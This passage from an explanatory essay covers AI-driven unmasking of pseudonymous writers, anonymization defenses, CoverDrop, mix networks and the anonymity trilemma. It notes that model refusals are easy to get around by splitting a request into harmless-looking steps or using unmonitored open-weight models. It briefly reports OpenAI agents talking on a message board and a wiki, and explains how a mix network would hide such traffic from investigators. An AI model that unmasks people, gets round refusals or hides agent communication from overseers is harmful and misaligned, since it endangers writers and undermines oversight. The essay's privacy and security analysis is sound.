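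The method depends on the model having seen a lot of the person's other writing. Fable 5.2 identified none of the reviewers whose names it reported as unfamiliar. On Reddit, it named the account behind 31% of recent comments, but the rate varied from 2% for people who hadn't posted in that forum over the previous year to 69% for those with more than 500 posts there. Opus 5.5, which is less than two months older, named 17% overall. Someone who has published almost nothing is fairly safe from this method for now, though an agent could still try to identify them by searching for the facts they mention.

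Claude couldn't name Piper's friends who had little public writing. But when she gave it one friend's messages from a group chat, it named two other members of the group, both close friends of the one who wrote the messages. Piper thinks people pick up habits of style from those around them. If Ana's employer ran the same test on her post, a model might name Ben because he has a blog and she doesn't.

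### Debate under a false name

Dissidents, whistleblowers and people with unpopular opinions use pseudonyms to argue in public without risking their jobs or their freedom. A lasting pseudonym also lets readers judge a writer by what she has said before, so they take a warning from a well-known account more seriously than one from an account created that morning. But a long record also gives a language model more text to match with her other writing, so a new account is safer for her even though readers are more likely to ignore it.

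Deleting a post doesn't delete other people's copies or remove it from a model that has already trained on it, and a better model may be able to identify its author in five years. A government could therefore wait to see which pseudonymous critics become influential and then identify them.

Piper expects that within a year or two companies will be able to identify former employees from detailed anonymous reviews on Glassdoor, a site where people rate their employers. She may be right about people who write a lot elsewhere. These studies measure how often models identify writers, not how many writers stop posting because of it. But Wikipedia readers avoided sensitive articles in 2013, when they had much less reason to think anyone was looking for them personally.

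Some forms of public dissent expose very little of a person's writing. The 267 people who signed *Pacing the Frontier* anonymously added no words of their own, so no model could identify them from the text. Six officials could publish one short statement, and its style would point at most to whoever drafted it. But they would first have to agree on it, which would take the private conversations they were trying to avoid.

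### What the defenses achieve

Wen and Li compared several defenses on 143 artificial interviews based on public facts about real people. At least one attacking model had already identified the person behind each interview, so the identification rate before any defense is high. The figures are averages over 12 model configurations, most of them with web search.

| Defense | Share of attempts that identified the person |
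|---|---|
| None | 75% |
| Masking names and similar identifiers | 62% |
| Masking, then paraphrasing | 46% |
| Removing passages that a model trained on earlier attacks considers risky | 35% |
| Replacing true details with false ones | 34% |
| Instructing the attacking model to protect privacy | 22% |

Masking names does little to protect anonymity because a role, a project and a date can together identify someone. Adding false details works better, but a whistleblower who changes the facts damages her own case. Some models also treated the contradictions these details created as errors in the transcript and identified the person anyway.

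More careful rewriting works better still. In *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, Li, Wen and Li (2026) took 53 of the real Anthropic interviews whose participants they could identify. After standard software masked the names, three attacking models still identified between 26 and 40 of the participants. Li and colleagues' own system finds the risky passages, rewrites only those, and tests the result against a simulated attacker. The best versions left between zero and seven people identifiable and kept 72% to 76% of the information a researcher would want. Models with downloadable weights rewrote the passages as well as a commercial model did, so a writer might not have to show her draft to an AI company. In these tests, however, a larger model with web search first chose which details to hide.

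Paraphrasing to disguise style protects well-known writers less than others. In Desai and colleagues' tests, paraphrasing cut Opus 5.5's accuracy on Reddit comments from 17% to 10%. But of 34 stories by authors very familiar to the model, it recognized 32 before paraphrasing and still recognized 27 or 28 afterward.

Lermen and colleagues suggest that websites limit bulk downloads and block automated collection. They didn't measure the effect, and their own Reddit data came from copies that anyone can already download. The closest test is Wen and Li's comparison of models with and without web search. For two of the strongest models, removing search completely would leave roughly half of the correct identifications, and limiting downloads would have a smaller effect.

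AI companies could also make their models refuse. Fable 5.2 gave no answer for 323 of 1,258 Reddit comments when Desai and colleagues used it through Anthropic's coding tool, but for only 14 when they used the ordinary programming interface. More refusals are therefore possible, but they are easy to get around. *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (2026) found that models typically reject only explicit requests to unmask someone. The stages of Lermen and colleagues' method look like ordinary summarizing and searching, and an attacker can run an open-weight model without any company monitoring its use. The 22% in the table is therefore a poor guide to what a determined attacker could do, since they wouldn't include the privacy instruction.

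Posting less probably protects a writer most, and it requires no one else's cooperation. In the film test, at 90% precision, the system identified 3% of people who had mentioned one film in both places and 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more. But a warning needs detail to be believed, and mentioning the missing logs would point to the few people who could have noticed they were missing, even if Ana disguised her style well.

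### Fraud, harassment and covert campaigns

Anonymity also protects people who threaten others, sell fake investments or use dozens of accounts to pose as unrelated people. Piper defends anonymity but admits that it fills her feed with abuse that people wouldn't post under their own names. A victim of harassment usually can't make a platform reveal who runs an account, and may not be able to afford an investigator. An agent that costs $4 could give the victim a name to take to the police.

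Linking accounts written by the same person could also expose covert influence campaigns. A minister who wanted his lists to look popular could have a few staff pose as hundreds of citizens, and by Kuran's reasoning the apparent support would keep real opponents quiet. Software that links the accounts might reveal that only a few people wrote them.

Lermen and colleagues didn't test their system on fraudsters, harassers or propagandists, who have more reason to hide than people who link to their own LinkedIn pages. A campaign can also have AI write its posts, which conceals the staff behind them. In Desai and colleagues' study, models named the author of only 1% to 4% of journal reviews that a detector had labelled as AI-written. Fable 5.2 was much better at identifying which company's model had written a text, and was right more than 99% of the time for Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. An investigator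 could then ask that company, which may have records of who used the model.

A wrong match can do serious harm. In Wen and Li's tests, when the right person appeared in the search results but a model chose someone else, it usually named a specific innocent person. Investigators have treated matches from online writing as leads. In 2013 an American tax investigator connected Ross Ulbricht to Silk Road, an online drug market, through old forum posts, one of which gave an email address containing his name. Agents still waited until he was logged in as the site's administrator before arresting him.

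## Channels built to hide that people are talking

If Ana decides that a public post is too risky, she can write to a reporter privately. Signal would encrypt her message, but someone watching her connection might notice that she used the app shortly before a story appeared. CoverDrop is one of a few systems that try to hide even that. Researchers at the University of Cambridge designed it, and The Guardian added it to its news app in 2025 under the name Secure Messaging. Every copy of the news app sends encrypted messages of the same size, nearly all of them dummies, so a watcher can't tell which readers are writing to a reporter.

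### How a message gets through

*CoverDrop White Paper* (Hugenroth, Cutler and colleagues, 2025) describes the version The Guardian uses. Suppose Ana has had the app for years and wants to tell a reporter about the missing logs.

1. She opens the feature, chooses a reporter and types her message, which can usually be a little over 800 characters long. The app compresses the text and pads it to a fixed size. It then encrypts the message for the reporter, and again for a server in The Guardian's offices called the CoverNode.
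2. Every reader's app keeps a queue of eight encrypted messages, normally all dummies. Ana's message replaces the first dummy in her queue.
3. When any reader leaves the app, it waits for a random time, typically ten minutes on average. It then sends the first two messages in the queue and replaces them with new dummies.
4. The CoverNode removes the outer layer of encryption, which shows it which messages are dummies, and discards those. It shuffles the real ones, adds new dummies to make a batch of fixed size, and publishes the batch as a "dead drop".
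5. The reporter's software downloads every dead drop and tries to decrypt everything in it. Only messages meant for that reporter will open.

Replies travel back in much the same way. Every reader's app downloads the recent replies, at most once a day, and can decrypt only those addressed to its owner.

In the original 2022 design, each phone sent one message an hour, which proved unreliable because phones restrict what apps can do in the background. Sending messages when a reader leaves the app reveals little, since a watcher can already see the app fetching news. Light Blue Touchpaper's *CoverDrop* explains that the system has to use little data because that data belongs to ordinary readers, most of whom will never contact a reporter.

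### The size of the crowd

A sender's anonymity set is everyone who, as far as a watcher can tell, might have sent the message. Hugenroth and colleagues imagine five million people opening the app twice a day. Their phones send about 850,000 messages an hour, of which perhaps 100 are real. The CoverNode publishes a batch of 500 for every 500,000 messages it receives, or about every 35 minutes. Each phone sends two messages at a time, so those 500,000 come from about 250,000 visits to the app, and Ana could be almost any of the people who made them.

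In this scenario, her message would take about half an hour on average to reach the dead drop. A reply could take more than a day because the app rarely checks for replies. She couldn't get advice from a reporter before tonight's launch meeting.

The minister would start with his ten officials, not 250,000 suspects. If The Guardian publishes a story about his lists and only two of the officials have its app, he may reasonably suspect those two. An official who installed the app a week earlier would look even more suspicious. CoverDrop therefore works best for people whose colleagues already read the same newspaper on their phones. More newspapers could increase the number of possible sources by adopting the system, and the University of Cambridge says the code is open source partly to encourage them.

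### A phone that looks unused

Someone may also seize Ana's phone. The app creates an encrypted file of fixed size on every reader's phone and updates the file's date each time the app starts. If a reader has never used the feature, the file is empty and nobody knows its passphrase, so finding the file on Ana's phone doesn't show that she used the feature. The app also keeps the file out of backups and turns off crash reporting while the feature is open, because a crash report could include the name of the screen Ana was using.

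Ana's passphrase is three words chosen at random from a list of 7,776, which gives about 470 billion combinations. A security chip in the phone takes about a second to test each one, so trying them all would take more than 14,000 years. About half of Android phones lack a suitable chip, and their users get five words instead. If someone makes Ana try to unlock the file and she types the wrong words, the app displays a message that a failed attempt doesn't mean anyone has used the feature.

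### What CoverDrop leaves exposed

The designers assume an adversary who can watch all of Ana's internet traffic, read everything on the cloud servers and seize her phone once. They also assume that she would notice the seizure, because an adversary who secretly copied the phone twice could compare the copies and see that the file had changed. The system also depends on the Guardian being honest, because anyone with the CoverNode's keys could work out which readers had sent real messages.

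Spyware that records the screen defeats most of these protections, as their designers acknowledge. If the minister could watch the officials type, he would no longer need to analyse their traffic.

A careless recipient can also expose a source. The designers interviewed five journalists at The Guardian, who said that a source rarely stays anonymous to the reporter, because the reporter has to check the source's story. They preferred to build trust in person, and their favourite digital channel was Signal. Once Ana moves to Signal, CoverDrop no longer hides that she is talking to a reporter. If the reporter writes that a source made contact on Tuesday evening, the minister can also rule out every official whose app sent nothing around that time.

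The Open Technology Fund, which supports tools against censorship and surveillance, paid for a security audit of CoverDrop. The developers fixed all seven main vulnerabilities that the auditors found, and resolved 21 of the 26 lesser weaknesses fully or in their main points. A code audit doesn't protect against carelessness by reporters.

### Mix networks

The CoverNode is a mix, a server that collects messages and sends them on in a different order. The cryptographer David Chaum published the idea in 1981. Tor's relays pass data on almost immediately, so someone watching both ends can match the bursts of traffic. A mix makes this harder by delaying messages and shuffling them with other people's.

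An adversary can attack a mix by filling a batch with his own messages until only one belongs to somebody else. When the batch comes out, he ignores the messages he recognizes and follows the one that remains. The CoverNode makes this harder by encrypting each message again before publishing it, so he can't recognize his own.

CoverDrop connects readers only to reporters. *The Loopix Anonymity System* (Piotrowska, Hayes and colleagues, 2017) describes a network that lets any two users exchange messages within seconds. Each user's software sends packets of equal size at random intervals, using a dummy when no real message is waiting. A packet passes through several layers of mixes, and each mix holds it for a random time. Some dummies loop back to their sender, which helps users notice if someone is blocking traffic. The design relies on honest service providers to keep out fake users, because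 a crowd of 1,000 would protect nobody if the minister's staff controlled 999 of its members.

Nym is a working network based on this design. According to *Hidden Services Protocol for Mixnets* (2026), Nym sends each packet by its own route through three layers of mixes. Each user always connects through the same entry gateway, so whoever runs that gateway can see when the user is online.

These networks have become much faster. Davitt, Ristea and Murdoch (2026), in *Are we collaborative yet?*, report that an early system, Mixmaster, had a median delay of 2.7 hours in 2006, while a more recent one, Karaoke, takes about seven seconds. They also asked people to fill in a quiz with a simulated partner while the software delayed each keystroke. Average delays of one and four seconds were usable, seven caused some difficulty, and ten spoiled the experience. Ordinary chat should tolerate longer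 delays than shared typing. Davitt and colleagues doubt that Nym's much shorter delays will protect people from the most sophisticated attacks.

AI may be used in such attacks. In *LLMix*, Mavroudis and Elahi (2025) trained a language model from scratch on simulated mix traffic instead of text. The simulation had 100 users and one mix, which collected 100 messages before sending them on. The model's task was to identify which of two users was writing to a particular recipient.

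| Messages from the true sender | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| 1 | 58% |
| 2 | 66% |
| 5 | 78% |
| 11 | 88% |
| 21 | 96% |

A standard measure of anonymity barely changed over the same period, because it treats messages one at a time and leaves out what a watcher learns by combining them. By that measure, each message could still have come from any of about 57 people. The watcher's task was easier than in most real cases, since the watcher had already narrowed the suspects to two. Even so, the result suggests that a mix protects a single tip to a reporter much better than it protects six officials who write to one another every day.

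### The anonymity trilemma

Longer delays and more dummy messages make a watcher's job harder, but users dislike waiting and someone has to pay for the extra data. Das, Meiser and colleagues (2018) proved in *Anonymity Trilemma* that a network can't combine strong anonymity, short delays and little dummy traffic. Strong anonymity means that a watcher who sees all the network's traffic, and knows that one of two people sent a message, can do only negligibly better than guessing which one sent it.

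Their model divides time into rounds. Let ℓ be the number of rounds a message can spend in the network, and β the share of users who send a dummy in each round. Strong anonymity is impossible if

2βℓ < 1 − 1/poly(η)

Here η is the security parameter, a number that designers raise to make attacks harder, and poly(η) is a polynomial in it. The last term is close to zero, so in practice 2βℓ has to be about 1 or more.

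If a round lasts one second and messages may take up to ten seconds, β must be at least 1/20. Each user then sends a dummy in at least 5% of the 86,400 seconds in a day, or 4,320 dummies. The table gives the minimum for other delays, assuming 800-byte messages, the size CoverDrop uses.

| Longest delay | Dummies per user per day | Data per user per day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 43,200 | 35 MB |
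| 10 seconds | 4,320 | 3.5 MB |
| 1 minute | 720 | 0.6 MB |
| 1 hour | 12 | 10 KB |

If the watcher also controls c of the servers, ℓ − c replaces ℓ in the formula, which raises the number of dummies required. With three such servers, a ten-second delay requires 6,171 dummies a day instead of 4,320. A badly designed network can meet the bound and still fail to provide strong anonymity.

Real messages provide cover too. In an example from Purdue University's *Anonymity Trilemma*, a network that receives a million messages in a millisecond can hide them all with almost no delay, but one that receives a few per second can't. The later *Comprehensive Anonymity Trilemma* (Das, Meiser and colleagues, 2020) examines whether users can escape the trade-off by coordinating what they send. Coordination helps, but a trade-off remains unless every user sends something for every real message that anyone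 else sends.

In the designers' scenario, CoverDrop's active readers send about four messages a day. By the same arithmetic, strong anonymity at that rate would require delays of at least three hours, but CoverDrop's delays average about half an hour. This shortfall matters mainly if the recipient helps the watcher, because the proof assumes that the watcher controls the recipient and so knows when the message arrives. If the reporter is honest, the watcher sees only dead drops of constant size.

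### An AI assistant in a private chat

Ana might want a language model to shorten her message or summarize a long group chat. If the model runs on her phone, the text can stay there. WhatsApp's Private Processing is Meta's attempt to offer similar privacy when the model runs in a data centre.

When someone asks for a summary, the phone connects through a relay run by another company, so Meta's servers don't receive the phone's internet address. The model runs on processors that encrypt their memory, which is meant to stop the machines' operators from reading it. Before sending any messages, the phone requires an attestation, a hardware-signed statement identifying the software that the hardware is running. The phone checks this against a public record of approved versions and stops if they don't match.

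An attestation covers only what the hardware measures. Trail of Bits, a security firm that audited the system for Meta, found that the servers loaded some settings after the measurement. An insider could have used these settings to change what the software did without changing the attestation. Meta fixed the problem. In October 2025, academic researchers showed a more basic weakness in this kind of hardware. Using a device costing less than $1,000, they extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD processors, in some cases including keys used for attestation. The attack requires physical access to the server, which Meta has and a remote hacker lacks. This supports dkg's argument that these protections are weakest against Meta itself.

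Even with perfect hardware, the model could still read the conversation. A sealed model has few ways to pass on what it reads, but it could distort its summaries. In fact, dkg warned of this even for a model on the user's own device. Two people discussing a fault in a model shouldn't ask that model to summarize their discussion. They can leave the assistant off, though neither can stop the other from pasting the chat into another assistant.

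### AI that brings people together

The research organization Forethought studies how society might prepare for advanced AI. Its *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* describes tools that would give AI a much larger part in private conversations. One is an AI facilitator that privately interviews three to 300 people, works out where they agree, and revises a proposal until most can accept it. Others would introduce people who share an interest, or let an AI auditor examine one organization's confidential records to answer another's questions.

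Like Callisto, a facilitator could collect the officials' refusals privately and announce them only once there were six. But if the minister controlled the facilitator, he would learn from its interviews how many allies each official was waiting for, something few people put in a message. Forethought acknowledges that AI negotiation can't be made secure enough for high-stakes use today.

Forethought also warns that confidential tools could help companies fix prices, criminals form gangs and small groups plot coups. AI companies might use them to collude against everyone else. Tools for introducing people are particularly tricky because they need to know what people really want. If others can see that information, they can use it for surveillance, but complete secrecy would help criminals find partners. Forethought expects some versions to do more good than harm, partly because people could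 use them to organize against these abuses, but it isn't sure which ones. It also argues that somebody will build the tools anyway, which is a good reason to study them early but a weaker reason to speed up their development.

### Keeping AI agents out

AI agents already find places to talk to one another. OpenAI's agents used a message board and a German wiki, both of which investigators could read. If the agents had used a mix network, investigators watching the network would have seen little more than a steady stream of packets of equal size, although the agents' written reasoning would still have revealed a lot.

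A company that tests agents can block their connections to known mix networks without checking whether anyone else is human. CoverDrop is harder to block because its messages pass through the same servers as The Guardian's news. But it delivers readers' messages only to reporters, so agents couldn't easily use it to organize among themselves. An agent could still send a tip, and the reporter would have to find out whether a person had written it.

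In 2024 Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig, Shrey Jain and colleagues described a more general method they called personhood credentials. An issuer, such as a government office, checks that an applicant is a real person who doesn't already have one of its credentials. The holder can then prove to a website that she has a valid credential without revealing which one. Even if the websites and the issuer compared records, they shouldn't be able to link her accounts.

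The issuer of a credential still has to establish that the applicant is a unique person, which may mean seeing a passport or scanning her eyes. World, a company that scans irises for this purpose, had to stop collecting data in Spain in March 2024 after the privacy regulator intervened. A government could also refuse credentials to its critics, or treat an application as suspicious if few people applied. A holder can also let an AI agent use her account, so credentials are better at stopping one person from running 1,000 accounts than at proving that a human is typing. Limiting accounts would still help a network like Loopix, which needs to keep out fake users.

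Meeting in person keeps agents out more reliably, as long as nobody brings a phone. Ana and Ben could leave their phones on at their desks, so that a search for phones switched off at the same time would miss them. The organizer could meet five colleagues this way, but not 500, and someone might see them together. Security teams use the same out-of-band method when an intruder is reading their email, and it needs no new technology.

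### Criminals and the possible limits

Police who can't read encrypted messages often rely on records of who contacted whom. A good mix network hides much of that too, so police have more reason to object to mix networks than to ordinary encryption. They could still hack the phones, as they did with EncroChat, but they would first have to work out whose.

CoverDrop mostly avoids this problem because it carries no files and criminals can't use it to write to one another. Even if someone found a way to split up a ten-megabyte video, it would fill nearly 20,000 messages. Criminals can still send reporters spam and threats, so the designers suggest limiting how many messages each internet address can send and are studying ways for a reporter to have an abusive sender blocked.

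A private channel for colleagues would need other limits.

| Limit | What it would make harder | Cost to people correcting an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Access by role, such as safety staff and inspectors | Use by outsiders | Excludes people like Ben, and the membership list becomes a list of suspects |
| Small groups only | Mass fraud and wide sharing of illegal material | Low for a board, high for a strike |
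| Disclosure after a fixed delay | Plots whose members fear later punishment | Exposes members if the person they opposed is still in power |
| Audit if a court approves | Serious crime, if someone suspects it in time | Somebody has to keep the keys |

Limiting the size of groups would do little against a coup, because a group big enough for six officials is also big enough for six officers plotting one. Delayed disclosure suits a case like OpenAI's, where Sutskever's testimony came almost two years after the vote and could no longer affect it. Delayed disclosure would frighten the minister's officials much more, since he might still be in office when their messages became public.

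Auditing messages later conflicts with good security. Reporters' software deletes each CoverDrop message key after two weeks, so that someone who steals a reporter's computer can't decrypt older messages recorded from the network. An auditor would need somebody to keep those keys, which would create the kind of target that Abelson and colleagues warned about. Letting any participant save a copy of the messages and give it to an investigator is less risky, but it works only if one of them is willing.

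Access by role is the most promising of these limits if it restricts who can receive messages rather than who can send them. Anyone with The Guardian's app can send messages, but only to reporters. An AI company could build the anonymous channel that SB 53 requires into an app that all its employees use, and give inboxes only to its independent directors and a regulator. Someone outside the company would have to run the server, and Ana would have to use her own phone. She could then warn a director without her employer seeing that she had written to anyone, but she would still need another way to ask Ben what he thinks.
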